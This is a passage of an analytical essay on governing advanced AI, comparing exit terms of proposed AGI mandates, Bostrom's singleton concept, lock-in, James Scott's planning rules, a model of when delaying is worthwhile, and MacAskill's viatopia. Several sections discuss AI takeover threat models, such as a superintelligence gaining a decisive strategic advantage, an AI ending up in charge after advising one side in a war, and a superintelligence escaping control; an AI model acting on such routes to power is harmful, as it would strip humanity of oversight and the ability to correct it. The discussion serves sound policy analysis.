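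A plan that depends on a powerful AI also needs limits on what operators may ask the AI to do. Developers could train it to refuse everything except the approved task and let outsiders read a record of every request. They could also require several people to approve each request. Dividing the model weights among governments, as Forethought proposes, would make that rule harder to evade. But these measures leave the AI's abilities unchanged, and anyone who has the complete weights can probably retrain the model to drop its refusals.

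Deleting the AI after the act would be much safer, but when the first chip factory reopened, the team would no longer have the AI and would have to rely on somebody else to make the shutdown last. If the team keeps the AI, it has not finished using its power.

### Exit terms of the AI plans

Marsh complains that people compare designs for AGI institutions without much discussion of how the world would get out of them. An exit needs an event that ends the mandate, someone to certify that it has happened, and a rule for what to do if it never does. The table compares the plans on these points. Its last column is partly inferred, because the designers say least about failure.

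| Plan | What ends the mandate | Who certifies it | If nobody solves alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning all GPUs | Nothing specific | The team that acted | The team must keep acting or let others rebuild |
| MAGIC | No date or condition | Nobody named | Its research stops, but outsiders still may not build |
| Intelsat for AGI | A permanent settlement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 | The members, by negotiating | The members still have to negotiate by 2045 |
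| MIRI's agreement | Knowing how to build superintelligence safely | The member governments | The ban continues |
| Plan A | Great certainty about alignment, around 2040 | The two governments, relying on researchers | The ceiling stays for as long as the deal holds |

Only the Intelsat plan has a fixed date. A date can force governments to negotiate, but they may still fail to agree, and the United States would hold the largest share of the votes when that date arrived.

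Most of the other proposed mandates would end when alignment is solved, if they have a stated end at all. This condition has the same weakness as waiting for relations with Iran to become normal, because an honest official could find a reason to renew either mandate every year for half a century. Tests would help, but a certificate based on them wouldn't cover failures nobody had thought of.

The choice of certifier matters almost as much as the tests. An agency that exists to enforce a ban would lose its budget and importance if the ban ended, so it would have a reason to keep finding problems. A company that hoped to build the first superintelligence would have a reason to overlook them. Applying the Roman rule would mean giving the decision to people who would neither run the ban nor profit from its end, although few people who understand the technology would qualify.

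A ban that ends only when alignment is solved becomes permanent if alignment is never solved. If the ban expires anyway, companies can start racing again, perhaps with better algorithms. A treaty could instead fall back on a weaker rule, such as the licensing law Amodei wants, which would let a regulator block dangerous models without anyone tracking researchers or inspecting homes. Yudkowsky would probably consider that much too weak, but a coalition that chose its fallback at the start would at least have to admit that alignment research might fail.

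### What each kind of narrowness is worth

A limited scope weakens the resemblance to Scott's disasters. A coalition that only forbids large training runs can have a modest plan, because it does not have to design villages. It also depends less on local knowledge, and fewer people lose a say in how they live or work. But a limited scope does little to reduce the coalition's need for legibility and authority, because inspectors must still be able to see the chips and someone must be able to overrule a government that hides them.

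How much of life a mandate affects largely determines how many people a mistake would hurt. Planners can limit its reach for a time by leaving existing models alone, but they have much less control over that reach once training becomes cheap.

Drafters have the most control over discretion, which they can reduce by writing exact limits and giving courts or a second body the power to enforce them. But someone would have to lower a compute limit as algorithms improved, and whoever did so would regain some of the discretion the limit was meant to remove.

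Duration is the weakest part of the defense. If a mandate has to be renewed indefinitely, its inspectors and its power to compel are as permanent as those of a plan never presented as temporary. Calling it "one-off" should not change its grade for legibility or authority on the four-feature scale. A ten-year mandate that really lapsed, with votes that its opponents could win, would deserve a "partial" for authority.

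Marsh does suggest a joint committee of Congress that would be narrow in all four ways. It would investigate AGI development for two years and could hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but could not stop anyone from training a model.

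## Singletons and permanent settlements under Scott's four rules

Marsh's two-year committee is about as limited as a mandate can be. A permanent settlement covering the whole world is the opposite extreme. Discussions of this possibility often use Bostrom's word "singleton", which covers much more than the world dictatorship it suggests.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. He uses it for a world order with a single agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence or supremacy, and it has effective control over major matters such as taxes and the division of territory.

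### Kinds of singleton

A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart would all be singletons. Bostrom's loosest example is a moral code whose followers treat each other better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow the code and can tell who else does, outsiders have a selfish reason to join. If the code then coordinates what people do worldwide, Bostrom counts it as a singleton, although nobody is in charge.

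He also warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid or meddlesome, as large bureaucracies often are. A machine might enforce a few background conditions for security and be almost undetectable in daily life. The only trait all singletons must share is the ability to solve coordination problems for the whole world.

Calling an arrangement a singleton therefore does not settle whether it resembles Scott's failed schemes. The table shows how two very different singletons rate on the four features.

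| Feature | Rule by whoever wins an AI race | A self-enforcing moral code |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed legibility | Strong: the winner has to watch everyone who might build a rival system | Partial: people must be able to tell who follows the code, but no central office keeps the records |
| Confident master plan | Strong if the winner has a design for society, partial if it only wants to stay in power | Absent: the result comes from many people's separate choices |
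| Concentrated authority | Strong: nobody can overrule the winner | Absent: no single body gives orders |
| Sidelined local actors | Strong: people cannot refuse, and the winner does not need their help | Partial: people can refuse, but everyone who has joined will treat them worse |

A world republic would fall between the two, since voters could remove its leaders but nobody outside could overrule it. The moral code gets the mildest grades, but it might still be unpleasant to live under. A dissenter can at least petition a government, but nobody would have the authority to grant exceptions to a code that everyone enforced on everyone else.

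### Why anyone would want one

Bostrom's best argument for a singleton is that it could stop arms races, which no country can safely quit on its own. He argues similarly that it could prevent a race to colonize space, which might burn up most of the resources the racers wanted. He also thinks a singleton created in advance could share the benefits of a new technology more fairly than one that arose because a single state or small group developed the technology first and used it against everyone else.

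Bostrom worries mainly that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. When one country ruins its economy, others may overtake or invade it, its people can emigrate, and more successful neighbors can inspire its reformers. Tanzania could buy food abroad when its villages failed to grow enough, but under a bad singleton there would be no outside society to buy from. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce this danger by keeping a variety of societies within it, but they would survive only as long as the singleton tolerated them.

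Bostrom thought in 2005 that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because people have organized themselves into ever larger groups, from bands of hunters to states and international bodies. That trend is weak evidence, because joining a larger group usually helped people compete with other groups, and a world government would have no other group to compete with.

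### A decisive lead

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes how a singleton could form without general agreement. The first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination, and could then keep everyone else from catching up.

Members of an online reading group argued about this idea under *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014). One cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that European diseases and many local allies accounted for much of their success. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the Plan A team, replied that an AI might have human allies too. It could advise one side in a world war and somehow be in charge when the war ended.

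Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted that a project could get so far ahead unless its abilities jumped suddenly. He pointed out that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought AI was better suited to producing things than to war, so somebody with an army would probably confiscate a rich AI company's assets before the company could conquer anyone. He agreed that a very fast jump could give its owner a decisive lead, especially if it surprised the rest of the world.

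Christiano's numbers look less reassuring now. Anthropic's computing commitments alone come to roughly $50 billion a year, so a company of that size would need a jump about fifty times smaller. The American government's June order to Anthropic suggests that his point about confiscation has held up better.

When the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it had something like a decisive lead, but it did not try to rule the world. *Superintelligent takeover*, Walker's article based on Bostrom's chapter, attributes this to human considerations that might not restrain an AI. For example, people are wary of risking everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, as Dialogue, the magazine Walker edits, explains. An AI without that caution might take the bet. However, this comparison concerns an AI acting for itself. If people controlled the AI, their caution would still have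 some influence.

### How a settlement could become permanent

A property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. *What is lock-in?* takes this definition from the researcher Lukas Finnveden. Lock-in is not bad by definition, since the property could be a ban on slavery as well as a dynasty's rule. Popular support doesn't make it good. The philosopher Toby Ord describes a "desired dystopia", where people want the world they live in although it falls far short of what they could have achieved.

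No government has been permanent so far, because rulers die and their successors want something else, officials and soldiers stop obeying, or another country wins a war. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove these limits. An institution could store its goals digitally, with spare copies to correct errors, so the goals would not change from one generation to the next. AI systems could enforce them loyally, without the human helpers whose refusal can stop a coup today. If the institution had no outside rivals, nobody could overthrow it.

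A simple calculation shows why all of these conditions matter. Suppose that each year a regime has a 2 percent chance of collapsing in a succession struggle, a 1 percent chance of collapsing because people stop obeying, and a 1 percent chance of losing a war to a rival. It then has about an even chance of lasting 17 years. If AI solves the problems of succession and obedience but the rival remains, that figure rises only to 69 years. If the rival disappears too, and the remaining risks add up to 0.01 percent a year, it rises to about 6,900 years. The percentages are invented, but the example shows why a regime with perfect control at home would still not be permanent while it had capable enemies.

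A settlement might not last this long. Its founders would have to solve alignment well enough for the AI systems to pursue the same goals for centuries. Even if a constitution were copied perfectly, somebody would have to decide how it applied to things its writers never imagined, and those decisions could change its meaning over time. Bostrom adds that wider use of cryptography might make strong central control harder to achieve.

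If lock-in is possible, though, it would remove a remedy that Scott relies on. Scott tempers his condemnation of the great schemes partly because ordinary people eventually changed them or brought them down. He writes that people will completely remake any high-modernist plan if they have enough time and leeway. He thinks the dispirited work and resistance of Soviet collective farmers did as much to end the farms as political changes in Moscow. People would not have this leverage over an institution whose machines did both the work and the policing.

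### Scott's rules for planners

In his last chapter, Scott blames the failures on planners who thought they were far smarter and more farseeing than they were, and that their subjects were far more stupid and incompetent than they were. He offers four rules of thumb that might make development planning less prone to disaster: take small steps, favor reversibility, plan on surprises, and plan on human inventiveness. He did not have world constitutions in mind, but the rules apply even more strongly to a plan that nobody could correct later.

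A planner who takes small steps makes a limited change and sees what happens before planning the next. Scott illustrates the rule with the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's remark that a mouse can fall down a thousand-yard mineshaft and walk away, whereas a horse splashes. Governments could follow this rule by transferring one power at a time, perhaps starting with control over the largest training runs, for a few years and in some regions before others. The regions that had not joined would help show what the change had done, but a settlement that covered the whole world at once would leave no region for comparison.

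Reversibility is the hardest rule for a singleton to follow. Scott quotes the ecologist Aldo Leopold, who wrote that "the first rule of intelligent tinkering is to keep all the parts". For a political settlement, the parts include national governments that still know how to govern. The settlement would be reversible if those governments could vote to take back their powers and the people or machines enforcing the settlement would obey the vote. But a singleton can, by definition, prevent any threat to its supremacy, including a vote to dissolve it, so it would be reversible only if it were built to allow its own dissolution.

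Planning on surprises means choosing plans that leave room for things nobody foresaw. Scott cites a leaflet from Yale's health clinic that advised people to eat as varied a diet as possible, because researchers had found many new essential nutrients in twenty years and would presumably find more. A settlement could do something similar by allowing many kinds of society and by stating its rules broadly enough for courts to adapt them, which is what Scott admires about the common law. Loyal AI enforcement would make detailed rules more dangerous, because the machines might apply them exactly, as workers do in a work-to-rule strike, but without ever stopping.

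Scott's last rule is to assume that people who join a project later will have or develop the insight to improve it. He would judge any planned form of social life by how much it promises to improve the skills, knowledge and responsibility of the people in it. A settlement could pass this test if later generations could amend it and regularly practiced doing so. The practice matters because Scott thinks narrowly planned environments make people less skilled and less resourceful, until they need the close supervision the planners had assumed they needed.

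Scott describes a 1991 congress in Moscow where agricultural specialists despaired over what three generations of collectivization had done to farmers' initiative. A woman from Novosibirsk scolded them, saying that farmers had survived those sixty years only by using their initiative and wits. They could do so because the rules had gaps. People who lived under perfect enforcement for sixty years might have had no chance to keep up those habits.

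### Where the rules conflict

Extinction is irreversible too, so the rule about reversibility can support a powerful authority as well as oppose one. If a ban on superintelligence is all that prevents extinction, a government that lets companies build it is making the less reversible choice. Scott says in a footnote that planners could waive the rule "if catastrophe seems imminent and quick decisions are essential". He doesn't say who should judge whether a catastrophe seems imminent, and nearly every leader who has taken emergency powers would claim that one did.

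But the exception covers only quick decisions. An emergency might justify closing a data center this week, but it is hard to imagine one that required settling the world's constitution permanently as quickly. So under Scott's rules, the danger of extinction can justify a strong temporary authority but not, by itself, a permanent one.

The other rules can conflict as well. Small steps take time, and a less cautious rival may finish first. People who are free to improve on a settlement are also free to invent the sort of technology Bostrom feared in his Vulnerable World Hypothesis. And if a settlement is easy to undo, both reformers and would-be tyrants can undo it.

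For this reason, even an open settlement has to make some things hard to change, such as regular elections or a ban on permanent rule. Entrenching a procedure is safer than entrenching a result, because people can still change their minds about everything else. But whoever writes the procedure decides a lot in advance, including who counts as a voter. If AI systems could vote and people could make billions of copies of them, the rule on who counts as a voter might determine every later election.

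### When waiting is worth the risk

A temporary authority gives people time to find out which permanent arrangement would be best, but the world has to survive the wait. Suppose people must choose between two constitutions and each is equally likely to be the right one. The right one is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing, and nobody can change the choice afterwards. Choosing now is therefore worth 50 on average. Waiting costs 10 but reveals the right constitution, so it is worth 90 if no disaster happens meanwhile. If *q* is the chance of a disaster that leaves nothing of value, waiting is better when

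(1 − *q*) × 90 > 50

This holds as long as *q* is below about 44 percent, which is a surprisingly high risk to accept. But it depends on the wait revealing the right answer for certain. If people would have only a probability *p* of choosing rightly after waiting, and the wait costs *c*, the limit becomes

*q* < 1 − 50 ÷ (100*p* − *c*)

| Chance of choosing rightly after the wait | Highest acceptable risk if waiting costs 10 | If waiting costs 30 |
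|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44% | 29% |
| 90% | 38% | 17% |
| 80% | 29% | None |
| 70% | 17% | Not worth waiting |
| 60% | None | Not worth waiting |

The limit falls quickly as people learn less from the wait. If a century of debate would raise the chance of choosing rightly only from 50 to 60 percent, even a perfectly safe wait that lost 10 units of value would be no better than choosing now. Anyone who proposes a wait should therefore explain how people would learn during it and how they would stay safe.

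The risk *q* also has to include the chance that the temporary authority refuses to leave. If the chances of extinction and of a takeover add up to 1 percent a year, the cumulative risk passes 44 percent after about 58 years and 17 percent after about 18. At 0.1 percent a year, it would take about 590 and 180 years. But *q* should count only the danger that a permanent settlement would have prevented, because a danger that would be just as great after the settlement is no reason to choose one early.

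Choosing now is worth more if people can correct a bad choice. Suppose that in half of the cases where they choose the wrong constitution, they can later replace it and end up with 90. Choosing now is then worth 72.5, and waiting is better only if the risk is below 19 percent. If they could always replace it, choosing now would be worth 95, and they would have no reason to wait. A constitution that people can amend in practice therefore provides much of the benefit of a long delay, with less need for a caretaker.

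People also disagree about how much is lost by waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only people who are already alive, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. His question of when to launch a technology has the same structure as the question of how to govern the world. In the example above, someone who put the loss from waiting at 50 or more would never wait.

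The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says its analysis leaves out other important factors, including the aim of minimizing existential risk regardless of who is alive today. That is a large omission when designing a permanent settlement, since nearly everyone who would live under it has not been born. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the case for rushing "abhorrent" in present circumstances, even though he is 58 and faster medical progress might save him.

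In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a risk of a few percent can surprisingly easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Whoever can end a wait might therefore gain by ending it earlier than everybody else would want. This is another reason not to let a single company or government decide when it ends.

### The long reflection

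Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have promoted a very ambitious version of waiting called the "long reflection". MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) describes it as a stable state of the world in which people are safe from calamity and debate what a good life is, to work out what the most flourishing society would be. They would not have to choose a final arrangement during an AI race.

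On the figures above, this could easily be worthwhile, provided that the period was safe. Keeping it safe would be a difficult political problem. For as long as the debate lasted, somebody would have to prevent wars and dangerous AI projects, and stop groups that were tired of debating from permanently seizing territory or resources. Anyone able to do all of this would have much of the power of a singleton. People would therefore have to decide who should hold that power before the long reflection began, even though the choice of a final society could wait.

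It is also unclear how much people would learn from a very long debate, because metis comes from practice. Tanzanian farmers learned to grow coffee among bananas by farming, and people may need to live under different political arrangements to find out which ones are good. If the caretaker discouraged large changes for the sake of stability, it would also stop many of the experiments that could inform the debate. This would lower *p* in the calculation, and the case for waiting is very sensitive to *p*.

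There is also no obvious way to tell when the reflection has finished. Philosophers have debated the good life for well over two thousand years without settling it. A caretaker who had to wait for agreement could stay in office indefinitely. A ban that ends only when somebody solves alignment has the same weakness. A fixed end date would avoid this, but it might force people to make a permanent choice before they were ready. It would probably be better if they never had to make one.

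### Viatopia

MacAskill's newer idea, viatopia, is broader and includes the long reflection as one possible example. He defines it as an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. He writes that people lost in the wilderness may not know where they should end up, but they still know to climb to higher ground and look around.

He suggests some things that would help a society whatever its aims, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help it choose well. For example, it should keep many futures possible and encourage people to reflect on their values, and better arguments should win out over time.

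MacAskill shares Scott's distrust of utopias. He notes that people in every generation have confidently described a perfect society and that their descendants found the mistakes obvious. But he also rejects the alternative of solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering" and which is close to Scott's rule about small steps. MacAskill thinks this approach has a lot in its favor but is not enough for the arrival of superintelligence, because many huge problems will come at once and people will need some way to set priorities. For example, they will have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

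This is a serious objection to using Scott's rules by themselves, although they give somewhat more guidance on priorities than it suggests. The rule about reversibility favors going slowly, because governments that slow AI down can usually speed it up again later, but nobody can easily withdraw a superintelligence that has escaped. Bostrom's surgery comparison shows the limit of this answer. Deaths from disease while governments hold back AI are also irreversible, and Scott's rules provide no way to weigh them against a risk to everyone.

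Viatopia is less of a master plan than Nyerere's villages were, because it leaves the final society open. On the four-feature scale, its grade for a confident master plan would be "absent" if the parties agreed on the procedure and "partial" if somebody imposed it on them. But MacAskill's wish to preserve people's options is in tension with his wish to make the viatopian structures hard to overturn. Even with no picture of utopia, the designers of those structures would have a lot of power, because they would have to decide which options to protect and how to tell whether the better arguments were winning.

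MacAskill calls his list provisional and plans to say more in later essays about what viatopia would look like in practice. So far he has described what it should achieve but not who would run it, which mostly determines how closely it resembles the schemes Scott describes. A confederation whose members could leave would be a fairly small step, but a world authority that set the terms of debate and could not be removed would be another master plan, even if it promised to leave the destination open.

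Charbel Raphael, replying to the essay on a forum, would combine viatopia with a more modest plan in which many small and medium-sized societies try out their own positive visions, while a separate budget goes to solving the most pressing problems one by one. Viatopia would be a shared culture that motivates people without dictating where they should end up. He thinks this culture is the hard part, because shared values usually emerge from history rather than design.

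His proposal fits Scott's rules better than the long reflection does, because people could compare the results of different experiments and abandon the bad ones. But the experiments would be safe only if no society could build something that killed its neighbors, so the societies would still need a common authority for a few dangers. Raphael cites the UN Charter as a successful agreement, which he says created alignment without uniformity. The Charter brought very different governments together, partly by giving the most powerful ones the veto that Baruch and Gromyko later disagreed over.
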